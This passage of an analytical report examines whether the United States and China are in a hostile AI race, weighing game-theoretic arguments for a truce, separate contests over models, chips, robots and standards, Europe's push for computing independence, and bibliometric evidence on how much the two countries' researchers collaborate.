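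But competitors would also move together, because they would pursue the same promising methods. The study dates from 2020, and it acknowledged that strong commercial interest in AI might be hiding the effect of national priorities. It suggested comparing AI with a field closer to government, such as aerospace.

Many researchers experience rivalry as imposed from outside. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that people and organisations were "at the mercy of international politics and governments". *Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) also blames American decoupling for breaking up global research. It appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and China has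 an interest in ending the restrictions, so it deserves the same caution as Nvidia's testimony.

Ren's complaint also counts against the conclusion, because if governments can interrupt scientific exchange whenever they choose, the exchange depends on their permission. American and Chinese scientists built their ties after the two countries opened diplomatic relations in 1979, during decades when both governments encouraged contact. The open research may have been a result of good political relations, in which case we can't expect it to create them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* notes that cooperation on AI between the two governments has been much more limited than cooperation in universities or industry. The premises about methods, shared gains and careers are mostly sound, but they support a conclusion about researchers and companies, and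 extending it to governments requires a further argument.

### A case for cooperation from self-interest

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, make an argument that does apply to governments. It relies on incentives rather than a shared research culture, so it would hold even if both countries stopped publishing, provided they stayed roughly level in AI.

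Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argued that if DeepSeek's R1 meant China had caught up, the United States should race less, though many Americans took the model as a reason to race harder. They doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced a better model than the one R1 matched. They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. It might be sensible to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent has all ten miles to go, but two runners on the same starting line should agree to call the race off.

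Suppose a country gains W if it wins the race, loses L if it loses, and neither gains nor loses under a truce. If its probability of winning is p, it should race only if pW is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must be greater than L/(W + L). If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, the country needs a better than 80% chance of winning. At parity the chance is about 50%, so racing makes sense only if W is greater than L. Few governments would value dominating the world more than they feared permanent domination by a rival. A truce would also keep most of the benefits of AI, such as economic growth and new medicines, so a country would need an even higher chance of winning to justify racing.

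One objection to the footrace comparison is that a runner wins the same prize by an inch or by a mile, while a longer lead in AI may bring a larger reward. Even a lead of months could matter if it grows. Goldstein and Salib discuss this objection and call such a contest a race with "momentum". In their example, AI that is 5% better might capture an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might capture 20%, which makes the second five points of lead worth three times as much as the first.

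They answer that momentum gives a country more reason to race when it is already well ahead. Extra effort gains least when two countries are nearly tied. Each can also match the other's spending, so both spend more and neither pulls ahead.

This answer is incomplete. The first five points are worth more than their immediate reward, because a country must gain them before it can gain the next five. A government that plans ahead may therefore race hard from a tie. Matching is also difficult for a country that cannot buy enough chips. The argument also implies that a country with a large lead should press on. An American official who thinks that unreleased models and more computing power put the United States well ahead could accept the whole analysis and still oppose a truce.

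The argument also depends on a truce being available. Goldstein and Salib agree that if the only options are winning and losing, both countries should race as fast as they can. They therefore propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and an equal split of the profits. If it stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would be tempted to use a new system before the other caught up, or to start a war for fear of falling behind.

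Each government would still worry that the other was racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals, though they admit that its checks broke down during the war in Ukraine. They think AI may be easier to monitor in one respect, because the governments would need to watch only the very best models, which require so much industrial capacity that it is hard to hide. More efficient training would not necessarily change that, since a developer who can do a lot with a small cluster of chips could do more with a large one. But a secret project would only have to beat the joint laboratory, and a breakthrough in methods might let it do so with far fewer chips than inspectors were looking for.

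## The case that there are several contests, only some of them hostile

Some writers think that training the best model, putting AI into factories and selling it abroad are separate activities, and that two countries could be enemies in one and partners in another. In their view, people who see AI as a strategic contest and people who see it as a shared science usually make the same mistake of treating it as one activity. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, the panellist Kyle Chan complained that the idea of a race "flattens everything".

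### Kahl on separate races

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the United States and China are in several contests. They compete over the most advanced models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards the world uses, and over putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines.

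The two countries' uneven results support him. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl put the best Chinese models months behind American ones and Chinese chips years behind. But China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed about 35,000. If having the best models brought success everywhere else, the United States would be unlikely to trail more than eightfold in robot installations. The comparison is imperfect, since many factory robots run without modern AI and China has more factories.

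Kahl also criticises the White House's Action Plan for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. That is a little unfair, since the plan also aims to maintain dominance, which is a continuing goal. His objection to a single ranking is stronger, because a government that measures only its best models could fall behind in other areas without noticing.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list five races: to innovate, to bring AI into the military and intelligence services, to bring it into the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety. They want the United States to win the first four, with strict export controls to help. Splitting AI into several contests therefore allows for the possibility that some are friendlier, but doesn't make them so.

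### Kulacki on different ends

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, goes further in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), arguing that American companies are pursuing superintelligence while Chinese companies mostly want practical products, especially "embodied" AI such as robots. If the two countries want different things, each could succeed without the other failing.

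The evidence for this is thin. Kulacki relies largely on one unnamed Chinese academic who spoke at a Tokyo meeting that his organisation co-hosted, and he acknowledges that the big Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI. The difference may also be shrinking. Caixin Global's *The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) describes the two paths as converging, with the United States trying to catch up in practical uses and China pushing harder for technical breakthroughs.

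China may also emphasize practical uses of AI more because it is short of chips than because it prefers them. The New York research firm Rhodium Group agrees in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China competes "on a different axis", by spreading cheap open models and putting them to use, but attributes this largely to American export controls. A country short of chips would sensibly concentrate on using AI well, even if it would rather have the best model. Kulacki is probably right that the two countries have had different priorities, but those priorities could become more alike once Chinese companies have enough computing power.

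### Where one country's gain is the other's loss

Whether a contest is hostile depends largely on whether success for one country leaves the other worse off.

Whether the contest over frontier capability is zero-sum depends on what a lead brings. A better American model does not make a Chinese one worse, and may even help Chinese developers see what is possible. But *The Great AI Game*, from the Vienna research institute oiip, calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models and the most computing power help to decide which of them dominates the world. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues instead that neither country is likely to gain a lead large enough for domination, which would require a breakthrough that the leader could keep from others. The second view fits the evidence better,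 since public models are only months apart, but this will not reassure a government that expects a small lead to compound.

The contest to adopt AI across the economy is much less hostile. If Chinese factories use AI to make goods more cheaply, American customers pay less for them, though American manufacturers of the same goods may lose sales. Each country can gain from better hospitals or more efficient offices without harming the other.

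Open models benefit users in both countries. Companies that charge for closed models lose business to free Chinese models, but they would lose it to free American ones too.

Hardware is different, because when chips are scarce, more for one buyer means fewer for the rest. According to Kahl's essay, American companies have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have around 10%. Each country can also withhold something the other needs. The American government restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Rhodium Group describes a Chinese "chokehold" over critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, which American robot and device makers need.

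Influence over the world's technology is zero-sum when measured by market share, because one country can gain share only if the other, or a third supplier, loses it. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks's test, under which the United States wins if 80% of the world uses American technology and loses if 80% uses Chinese technology.

Kahl's concern is partly political, because Chinese models often avoid or slant answers about subjects such as Taiwan. In a classroom exercise, he has had students give their memos on a South China Sea crisis to one American and one Chinese model and ask how China would respond. The answers were very different. The exercise doesn't show which model was more accurate, but it suggests why a government might care which models other countries use.

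Technical standards can involve both competition and cooperation. Suppose that each country values a common standard at 3 if the standard is its own and at 2 if it is the other country's, and that two incompatible standards are worth nothing to either. Both countries gain by agreeing on a standard, but each prefers its own. The outcome depends on how much each country cares about getting its way.

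Military adoption is the clearest case of strategic rivalry, though even this has exceptions. Kahl thinks drones and AI decision aids in Ukraine have mostly helped the defender, and if two countries both became harder to invade, both might be safer.

A race to the bottom on safety has no winner, because if competition leads American and Chinese developers to skip safety tests, both countries face a greater risk that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen or that an AI system will escape human control. Kahl expects the Chinese Communist Party to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously because it is "obsessed with control". American officials now also speak of cooperation and competition together, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

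### Zhang's red lines and cooperation list

Zhang Rui, an economics professor, proposed that governments write down which contests are hostile and which are not. The proposal appeared on 1 November 2026 in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, an article for Yicai, a Chinese financial news service. The shortened English version, Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), is credited to Zhang Yue.

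Zhang thinks it unrealistic to ask the two countries to stop competing over advanced chips, frontier models, industrial policy and military technology, but unnecessary to treat all AI as a matter of national security. Zhang proposes "competitive red lines and a cooperation list". The red lines would keep strict limits on military AI, the ability to attack critical infrastructure, advanced chip design and other highly sensitive technology. The cooperation list would cover AI safety, basic science, technical standards, intellectual property, energy-saving computing and help for developing countries.

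Zhang considers safety and crisis communication the most practical place to start. If an AI system acting largely on its own caused a cross-border cyberattack, the two governments would need a way to work out whether it was a malfunction, a crime or an act of state. On standards, Zhang argues that companies pay twice when they must pass one set of safety tests in China and an entirely different set in the United States.

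Scientific research would have three levels of openness. Governments would keep strict control of military, security and the most advanced critical technologies. They would allow limited cooperation, after reviewing each project, in fields with some strategic importance but a large public benefit. Basic AI science and research on safety, climate and energy would stay more open. Zhang suggests joint projects on forecasting extreme weather, new materials for storing energy, pure mathematics and astronomical data, under agreements that exclude military uses.

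The proposal is most useful for subjects that clearly belong on one list. Weather forecasting probably belongs on one and tools for attacking power stations on the other. Frontier models are harder to place, and neither list names them. Zhang expects competition over them to continue, and asks only whether companies should warn each other quickly about serious security flaws. But many American officials worry most about frontier models, so the lists leave the largest disagreement unresolved. Even pure mathematics is a less safe choice than it appears, since a faster way to factor large numbers would also break some codes.

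### Europe and the wish for independence

Some competitors in AI have goals other than coming first. European governments, for example, mainly want to depend less on the United States and China. In June 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could not risk relying on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals and energy grids running (The National, *Making our own choices*, 2026). In *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, McNeil (2026) described leaders' fear that foreign suppliers could "weaponize" this dependence. The top five cloud providers in the European Union are all American, and China has limited the supply of minerals that the industry needs.

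On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid to build seven "gigafactories", very large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It offered €10 billion of public money and hoped for another €20 billion from private investors. The seven sites would more than double the computing power of the Union's network of 19 AI data centres. But only about €1 billion was committed at the time, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026). The last deadline is now 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), so Europe was still taking bids in early December.

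The ambition has grown since. At the end of November the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan that The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) describes as a non-binding roadmap. Cuomo's *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026) reports that the target is 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. If American and Chinese companies kept the 80% that Kahl attributes to them, European companies would need three-quarters of the rest. The minimum for all seven gigafactories is 700,000 chips, a tenth of the number Kahl expected Nvidia alone to ship in 2025.

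Those chips will also be foreign. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a presentation by a Commission official (Ceccarelli, 2026), put Europe's dependence on outside suppliers of AI technology at about 100%. With its own data centres, Europe could keep its data at home and decide who gets computing time, but an American export ban could still stop it from replacing the chips. The Vienna institute thinks that hardly any country outside the United States and China can avoid such dependence, and that the others can choose only between forms of "managed dependency".

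Europe's wish for independence is competitive without being hostile. American cloud companies would lose some customers, and European buyers would compete with others for scarce chips, but European-owned data centres would not make the United States less secure. China's wish for self-reliance would look much the same to Washington if the two countries were allies. Independence is compatible with good relations, and it alarms other countries only when they fear what a rival will do with it.

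### Whether the contests can be kept apart

The main objection to all these lists is that AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the rivalry between the United States and China blurs the boundary between these uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. Kahl himself thinks "dual-use" understates the difficulty, and compares AI to electricity, which goes into everything.

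Money also connects the contests, because companies that sell AI services can spend the income on chips and research for the next frontier model. If a company put 40% of its sales into research, each extra $1 billion of foreign sales would add $400 million to its research budget. Kahl accepted this connection in the podcast. It is weaker for open models, because a free download brings in no money directly. The popularity of China's open models with programmers therefore does less for its frontier research than the same number of paying customers would.

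Factories also matter in war. Kahl points out that a country that designs a new missile with AI must still build it. China's lead in industrial robots is fairly harmless when the robots make telephones, but it would be a great advantage in a long conflict.

These connections weaken the case that the contests are separate, but they do not refute it. A lead in models has not given the United States a lead in robots, and commercial success takes years to turn into military strength. Because the contests affect one another slowly and unevenly, countries can compete in one while cooperating in another. That may become harder if AI progress speeds up, because governments would have less time to notice that a civilian advance had become a military one.

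### Regulating by use

Defenders of the view can also reply that governments have handled dual-use technology for decades by regulating what people do with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chlorine as a weapon but allows its use in purifying drinking water. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Kahl cites as a case of American and Soviet cooperation, lets countries without nuclear weapons run nuclear power stations if they accept inspections and do not build bombs.

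The American government already draws such lines for AI. In the autumn of 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, while Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its business customers. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) pointed out this difference between government and private use. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the contrast, but the contrast is fair.

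Rules of this kind work best on a government's own agencies and companies, and a rival's use is much harder to control. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and arms control officials could count bombers, but Kahl doubts that anyone could verify limits on a technology "laced into everything". A government that cannot see what a rival does with AI may therefore restrict something that every use requires, such as chips, and a chip ban affects hospitals as well as armies. In December 2025 President Trump tried a narrower rule, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. This can keep chips from known military buyers, but the American government cannot easily check what approved buyers later do with them.

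Zhang's joint projects would avoid much of this difficulty, because scientists from both countries would work on the same data and see what the others were doing. They would not know how either government later used the results, so the best subjects are those such as storm forecasting, where even a military use would pose little threat to the other country.

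## How much American and Chinese researchers work together

Joint research of the kind Zhang Rui proposes would build on existing collaboration. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. These papers are still a small part of what either country publishes, and their number has grown more slowly than the two countries' AI research as a whole. Writers tend to see either a close partnership or two communities drifting apart, depending on whether they start from the number of joint papers or their share of the total.

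### Joint papers at one conference

For his January 2026 WIRED article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, Will Knight counted the NeurIPS conference papers with authors at institutions in both countries. He found 141 among the 5,290 papers in 2025, and 134 among the 4,497 in 2024.

The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell from 2.98% to 2.67%. A fall of this size could easily be chance. If the true share was the same in both years, the best estimate of it is 275 papers out of 9,787, or 2.81%. Dividing the observed fall by its standard error (roughly, how much it would vary by chance) gives

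z = (0.0298 − 0.0267) / √(0.0281 × 0.9719 × (1/4,497 + 1/5,290)) ≈ 0.9

If the share had not really changed, a difference at least this large would still appear about a third of the time. Statisticians usually look for a z of about 2, and the share would have had to fall to about 2.3% to reach that. WIRED's description of the collaboration as "fairly constant" is therefore reasonable, though two years of data from one conference would reveal only a steep change.

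Knight used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to write a script that searched each paper's author field for American and Chinese institutions, and he checked as many of the results by hand as he could. He doesn't explain how the script treated American laboratories in China, such as Microsoft Research Asia, or authors with posts in both countries. There were only 141 joint papers, so a few dozen such cases would change the share noticeably.

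He also looked for each country's technology in the other's papers. Google's Transformer design featured in 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Meta's Llama models were a key element in 106. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors at American organisations. These counts don't show that Chinese researchers rely more on American models than American researchers do on Chinese ones, because WIRED does not give the total number of papers from each country. The Transformer figure is also a poor guide to how many papers depend on the design, because Llama and Qwen are themselves Transformers and researchers who use them have little reason to mention it.

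### Comparing joint papers with what chance would produce

Judging whether 2.7% is a high or low share requires an estimate of how much collaboration to expect. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) estimated the expected level for every pair of countries. They used 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 in OpenAlex, a free database of publications, and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, they built one network linking countries by the number of papers their researchers wrote together and another based on citations.

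Raw counts of joint papers mislead because some countries collaborate much more than others. In an example from their paper, Italy and France wrote 198 AI papers together in 2021, while Tunisia and France wrote 52. But Italy had 3,630 international collaborations that year and Tunisia had only 352, so France accounted for about 5% of Italy's collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's.

To allow for size, Gallo and colleagues compared the real networks with random ones in which countries don't favour any partners, such as neighbours, allies or countries that share their language. In this null model, each country has, on average, the same numbers of partner countries and collaborations as in the real network. Many sets of random networks would meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the most random set, which has the maximum entropy S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W), where P(W) is the probability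 of a network W.

They then drew 500 random networks for each year and averaged them to find the expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries. The z-score is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation across the random networks. A positive score means two countries work together more than their size would predict, and a negative score means they work together less.

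Two countries can write more papers together every year and still fall further below the number expected from their overall international collaboration. For example, if each country has 4,000 international collaborations and the totals for all countries add up to 20,000, a rough estimate multiplies the two countries' totals and divides by the sum, giving 4,000 × 4,000 / 20,000 = 800 expected joint papers. If each country's total then doubles while the sum rises to 30,000, the expected number becomes about 2,130. If the actual number also doubles, from 600 to 1,200, the shortfall still widens from 25% to 44%.

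Gallo and colleagues found that the United States and China have collaborated on AI research more than any other pair of countries since 2008. The number of collaborations kept rising, but the expected number was higher and rose faster. The z-score, which measures how far the actual number is above or below the expected one, fell from 2000 to 2021. Citations between the two countries followed the same trend.

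The z-score is unlikely to have fallen only because there were more papers to count, although that can happen. For two countries expected to write many papers together, the standard deviation in the maximum-entropy model is about as large as the expected number, so the score roughly tracks the percentage shortfall. In the invented example, it would go from about −0.25 to −0.44. The falling score for the United States and China therefore means that the gap grew as a percentage as well as in absolute size. The finding also held under two other null models.

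They conclude that the two countries "are holding back" on collaboration. The evidence doesn't go that far, because their results show most of the largest producers of AI research moving apart in the same way. Britain, Germany, Italy and France all collaborate strongly with smaller neighbours but not with each other, though countries such as France and Italy are not strategic rivals. As a country's research community grows, its scientists may have less need for foreign collaborators. A scientist in Beijing who wanted a specialist in machine translation in 2000 might have had to look abroad, but would have found several in the same city by 2021. The gap between the United States and China also began to widen well before 2018, when the American crackdown on research ties started.

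The collaboration data end in 2021, too early to show how researchers responded to the chip controls or to the rise of language models.

### Which way other countries lean

Most countries must choose among a few large research partners. China, the United States or a member of the European Union took part in about 90% of international collaborations in computer science as a whole, according to *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025).

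Gallo and colleagues examined whether the 30 most productive countries in AI had moved towards the United States or China, relative to expectation, between 2000 and 2021. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a rewiring method, which randomly swaps partners in the real network while keeping each country's number of collaborations the same. For example, an American paper with China and a French paper with Italy might become an American paper with France and a Chinese paper with Italy. The table compares the results for some of the countries.

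| Countries | Maximum-entropy model | Rewiring check |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Same |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | Same |
| Australia, Spain | Towards China | Towards neither |
| France, Israel, Netherlands | Towards both | Towards only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Towards both | Towards neither |

These changes don't show how strong each tie is. For example, India's tie with the United States weakened a great deal, but the two countries still work together more than chance would predict. In 2017–2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries, while China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours or countries with old connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

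The results for the two groups at the top of the table are the most certain. South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security, but their AI research moved towards China, so research ties do not simply follow alliances. The "bridge" countries that supposedly connect the two poles are much less certain, since no country moved towards both under the rewiring method. Gallo and colleagues reasonably trust the maximum-entropy model more, because nobody knows how many swaps the rewiring method needs and it rarely swaps the busiest links. They advise both powers to court the bridge countries, but this advice depends on a group that does not appear under the rewiring method, which is also reasonable.

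The two ways of counting can give different results, as they do for Britain. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, a press release from the research technology company Digital Science, names China as the strongest AI research collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union, using data up to 2024. Gallo and colleagues find that Britain is moving away from China. Both can be right, because China produces so many papers that Britain could write more papers with China than with any other country and still write fewer than expected.

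The signs that China is finding new research partners are clearer outside AI. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, covers 74 critical technologies. After adjustment for each country's output, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th among China's research partners in 2005 to eighth in 2024. Pakistan did almost no joint work with China in 2005 but was its seventh most intensive partner in 2019, largely through research on nanomaterials. Italy has also steadily deepened its scientific ties with China, while British ties levelled off from 2021.

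### Whether joint work has passed its peak

The number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers grew fast in the 2010s. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) put it at 9,660 in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. The United States and Britain, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560 together. The American and Chinese total was slightly below its 2019 peak, and Raymond Perrault, who helped lead Stanford's AI Index, thought it unclear whether the dip came from late data, a temporary disruption or a more lasting change.

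Late data seem to be at least part of the reason for the reported dip in joint papers after 2019. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, cite the following year's AI Index, in which joint papers grew by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. That was the slowest growth of any year since 2010, so by this later count the number did not fall after 2019, though its growth slowed suddenly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found a similar rise of about 3% in 2021 from its own data.

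Collaboration between American and Chinese researchers was holding up better in AI than in other fields at the time. ETO compares its figure with one from Japanese government analysts, who found that joint American and Chinese papers across all research fell by 5% in 2021, the first drop in 28 years, while international collaboration in general rose by 7%. ETO warns that the two figures come from different databases, so part of the difference may not be real. Even in AI, joint papers had almost stopped growing while the field as a whole was growing rapidly.

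ASPI analyzed more than seven million papers from the Web of Science, a commercial database, and found that joint work across the 74 technologies it tracks peaked in 2019. In 2016, nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists. That share has since fallen to slightly more than a quarter, although the United States remains China's largest partner.

ASPI also calculated what it calls collaboration intensity, I = C / √(R₁ × R₂), where C is the amount of joint work and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research outputs. If both outputs double and joint work grows by half, intensity falls by a quarter. On this measure, collaboration between the United States and China is drifting back towards its 2005 level.

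ASPI attributes the decline to government policies on research security. Those policies would be expected to produce a peak in 2019, but so would the pandemic that began just afterward. Both governments restricted entry in early 2020, and almost six years later, daily flights between the two countries were still at less than 30% of their earlier number (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

For AI alone, the longest series comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led by Marina Yue Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. They studied 1.4 million papers from the Web of Science, dated 2000 to 2025, and divided the period into four phases:

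- 2000–2009: a network led by Western countries
- 2010–2016: the rise of China
- 2017–2021: peak collaboration, despite political strain
- 2022–2025: "strategic bifurcation"

This is the best evidence that AI eventually followed other fields, because it continues after 2021. It is also consistent with the steady NeurIPS figures WIRED found for 2024 and 2025, since both years fall in the last phase. Collaboration could have dropped before 2024 and then levelled off.

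### The reported fall in machine learning

Li and colleagues studied five branches of AI separately, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. In 2020–2024, links between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of international links between authors. The share was highest in research on the web and information retrieval, at about 15%. In machine learning, which covers NeurIPS and two similar conferences, the share was only about 8%, and the United States worked more with Britain and with Germany than with China.

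International collaboration of every kind also appeared to collapse in machine learning. The share of papers with authors in more than one country fell sharply, to well below that of any other branch. In computer vision, the share had been growing and was about 40% in 2020–2024. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between the United States and China caused the decline in machine learning.

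This explanation cannot account for much of the fall. American-Chinese collaborations make up an eighth of international work in AI as a whole. If they once had the same share in machine learning, ending all of them would have removed only an eighth of that work. Most of the decline must have come from other pairs of countries or be an artifact of the data.

There are good reasons to doubt the data. Some famous papers in Li and colleagues' lists have no recorded institution, including the one that introduced PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build their models. Their method would count such papers as neither international nor industrial. The share of machine-learning papers with company authors also fell sharply in 2020–2024, to 11.4%, when companies were building most of the leading models. Missing institutions would lower both this share and the share of international papers.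 *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) used the PDFs of conference papers instead of publication databases because the databases leave out some articles and details. The 8% figure is more reliable than the fall in international papers because it compares only links that the database recorded.

Li and colleagues also report the proportion of co-author pairs who work in different countries. It peaked in most branches in 2010–2014 and then declined, a decline they again link to relations between the United States and China. But this measure also depends on team size. In a paper with n authors, one of them abroad, the proportion of cross-border pairs is 2/n, or 67% for a team of three and 40% for a team of five. The average team grew by about two people between the early 2000s and the early 2020s, so the measure would have fallen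 somewhat even if every team had kept its foreign partner.

### How the figures fit together

The main studies differ in the years they cover, the papers they include and what they compare joint work with.

| Source | Years | Papers | Joint work compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | 2024–2025 | NeurIPS | All papers at the conference |
| Gallo and colleagues | 1990–2021 | AI papers in OpenAlex | Random networks |
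| Zhang and colleagues | 2000–2025 | AI papers in the Web of Science | Earlier and later phases |
| Li and colleagues | 2000–2024 | 13 AI conferences | All international links |
| ASPI | 2005–2024 | 74 technologies in the Web of Science | The two countries' total output |
| ETO | 2020–2021 | AI papers in its own collection | The previous year |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the percentages are shares of different totals, as the last column shows. WIRED's 2.7% is a share of all papers, while Li and colleagues' 12.4% is a share of international links. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) summarises a report from Singapore on 118,000 AI papers from early 2025 to early 2026, of which 29.9% involved institutions in more than one country. If 8% to 12.4% of those international papers had both American and Chinese institutions, they would make up 2.4% to 3.7% of all papers,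 a range that includes WIRED's result. This is only a rough check, because a paper with authors in three countries contains several links, but it suggests that the two studies found about the same amount of collaboration.

The share of papers written jointly can also fall without anyone ending a partnership. According to Hung, China's share of the world's AI papers more than doubled between 2015 and 2025. If the number of joint papers had stayed the same, their share of Chinese research would have fallen by more than half. A fall in ASPI's intensity measure or in Gallo and colleagues' z-score is therefore weaker evidence of political separation than a fall in the number of joint papers would be.

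Paper counts also depend on what is classed as AI. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) used ETO's data to report more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade. Stanford HAI's figures imply about 29,000 for 2019 to 2021 alone, which would leave an average of about 2,400 for each of the other seven years. That seems implausibly low for a partnership that had been growing fast for most of the decade, so the two sources probably count different papers as AI. This makes their totals unsuitable for comparison, though their trends are still worth comparing.

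Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that the number of joint papers grew until about 2019, and that growth then slowed or stopped. Relative to the two countries' output, the number began to fall much earlier. It is less certain how far the number has dropped since 2021, because the study that best covers those years describes phases of the whole international network, which may not match what happened in this one partnership.

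### What co-authorship misses

Company research is largely absent from these counts. Engineers at frontier laboratories usually write technical reports only with their own colleagues. None of the 15 companies that appeared most often in the machine-learning papers Li and colleagues studied was Chinese. This probably has more to do with where Chinese companies publish than with how much research they do, since Alibaba was a leading participant in several other branches.

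Informal help is harder still to count. Katherine Gorman, a spokesperson for NeurIPS, told WIRED that students and advisers often keep collaborating long after the student has left. Some of this work ends in a joint paper, but advice on a draft or a tip about a failed experiment usually doesn't. Researchers may also have a reason to leave a partner's name off a paper. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a brief on a 2026 experiment, describes how American evaluators mark down work with partners based in China. The experiment covered robotics and three other fields, though not AI as such.

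Migration can raise or lower the co-authorship figures. When a researcher leaves Beijing for a job in California and writes with new colleagues there, the paper counts as purely American, however much she learned in China. If she returns to Beijing and finishes a project with the same colleagues, the paper counts as an international collaboration, although nobody has gained a new partner. AlShebli and colleagues found that people who move write a large share of their later papers with someone in the country they left, so a change in migration will eventually affect co-authorship too. These moves are hard to trace because databases mix up people with common Chinese names. For example, OpenAlex attributes 19,030 publications to a single Xiaohong Chen.

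Citations record some of what researchers learn from each other without contact, but citation databases can miss many of them. Li and colleagues found that OpenAlex had at most about a tenth of the 206,819 citations that Google Scholar listed for the Transformer paper, partly because OpenAlex treats the preprint and the conference version as separate works. Gallo and colleagues also used OpenAlex when they found that the United States and China cite each other less than expected. Their comparison still holds if missing citations are equally common everywhere. It would understate how much the two countries cite each other if American and Chinese authors were especially likely to cite each other's preprints, which are often the quickest way to read work from the other country.

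## What American and Chinese laboratories make public

Counts of joint papers miss most company research, but companies now build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), in its February count, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to universities alone. So how much researchers in the United States and China can learn from each other depends heavily on what a few companies choose to release.

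### Results, methods, weights and data

A laboratory can publish any of the following and keep the rest private.

| Release | What outsiders can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Check a finding and use it | OpenAI's mathematical proofs |
| Methods | Build a similar system, if they have the chips and data | Google's Transformer paper |
| Weights | Run the model, test it and adapt it | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
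| Training data and code | Repeat the training, or look for faults in it | Ai2's OLMo models |

OpenAI has published proofs that reveal little about the system that found them. On 6 October 2026 it released hundreds of mathematical results found by its AI, which the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even slightly better approximations are extremely hard to compute. OpenAI supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so a mathematician in Beijing can confirm the result without trusting OpenAI.

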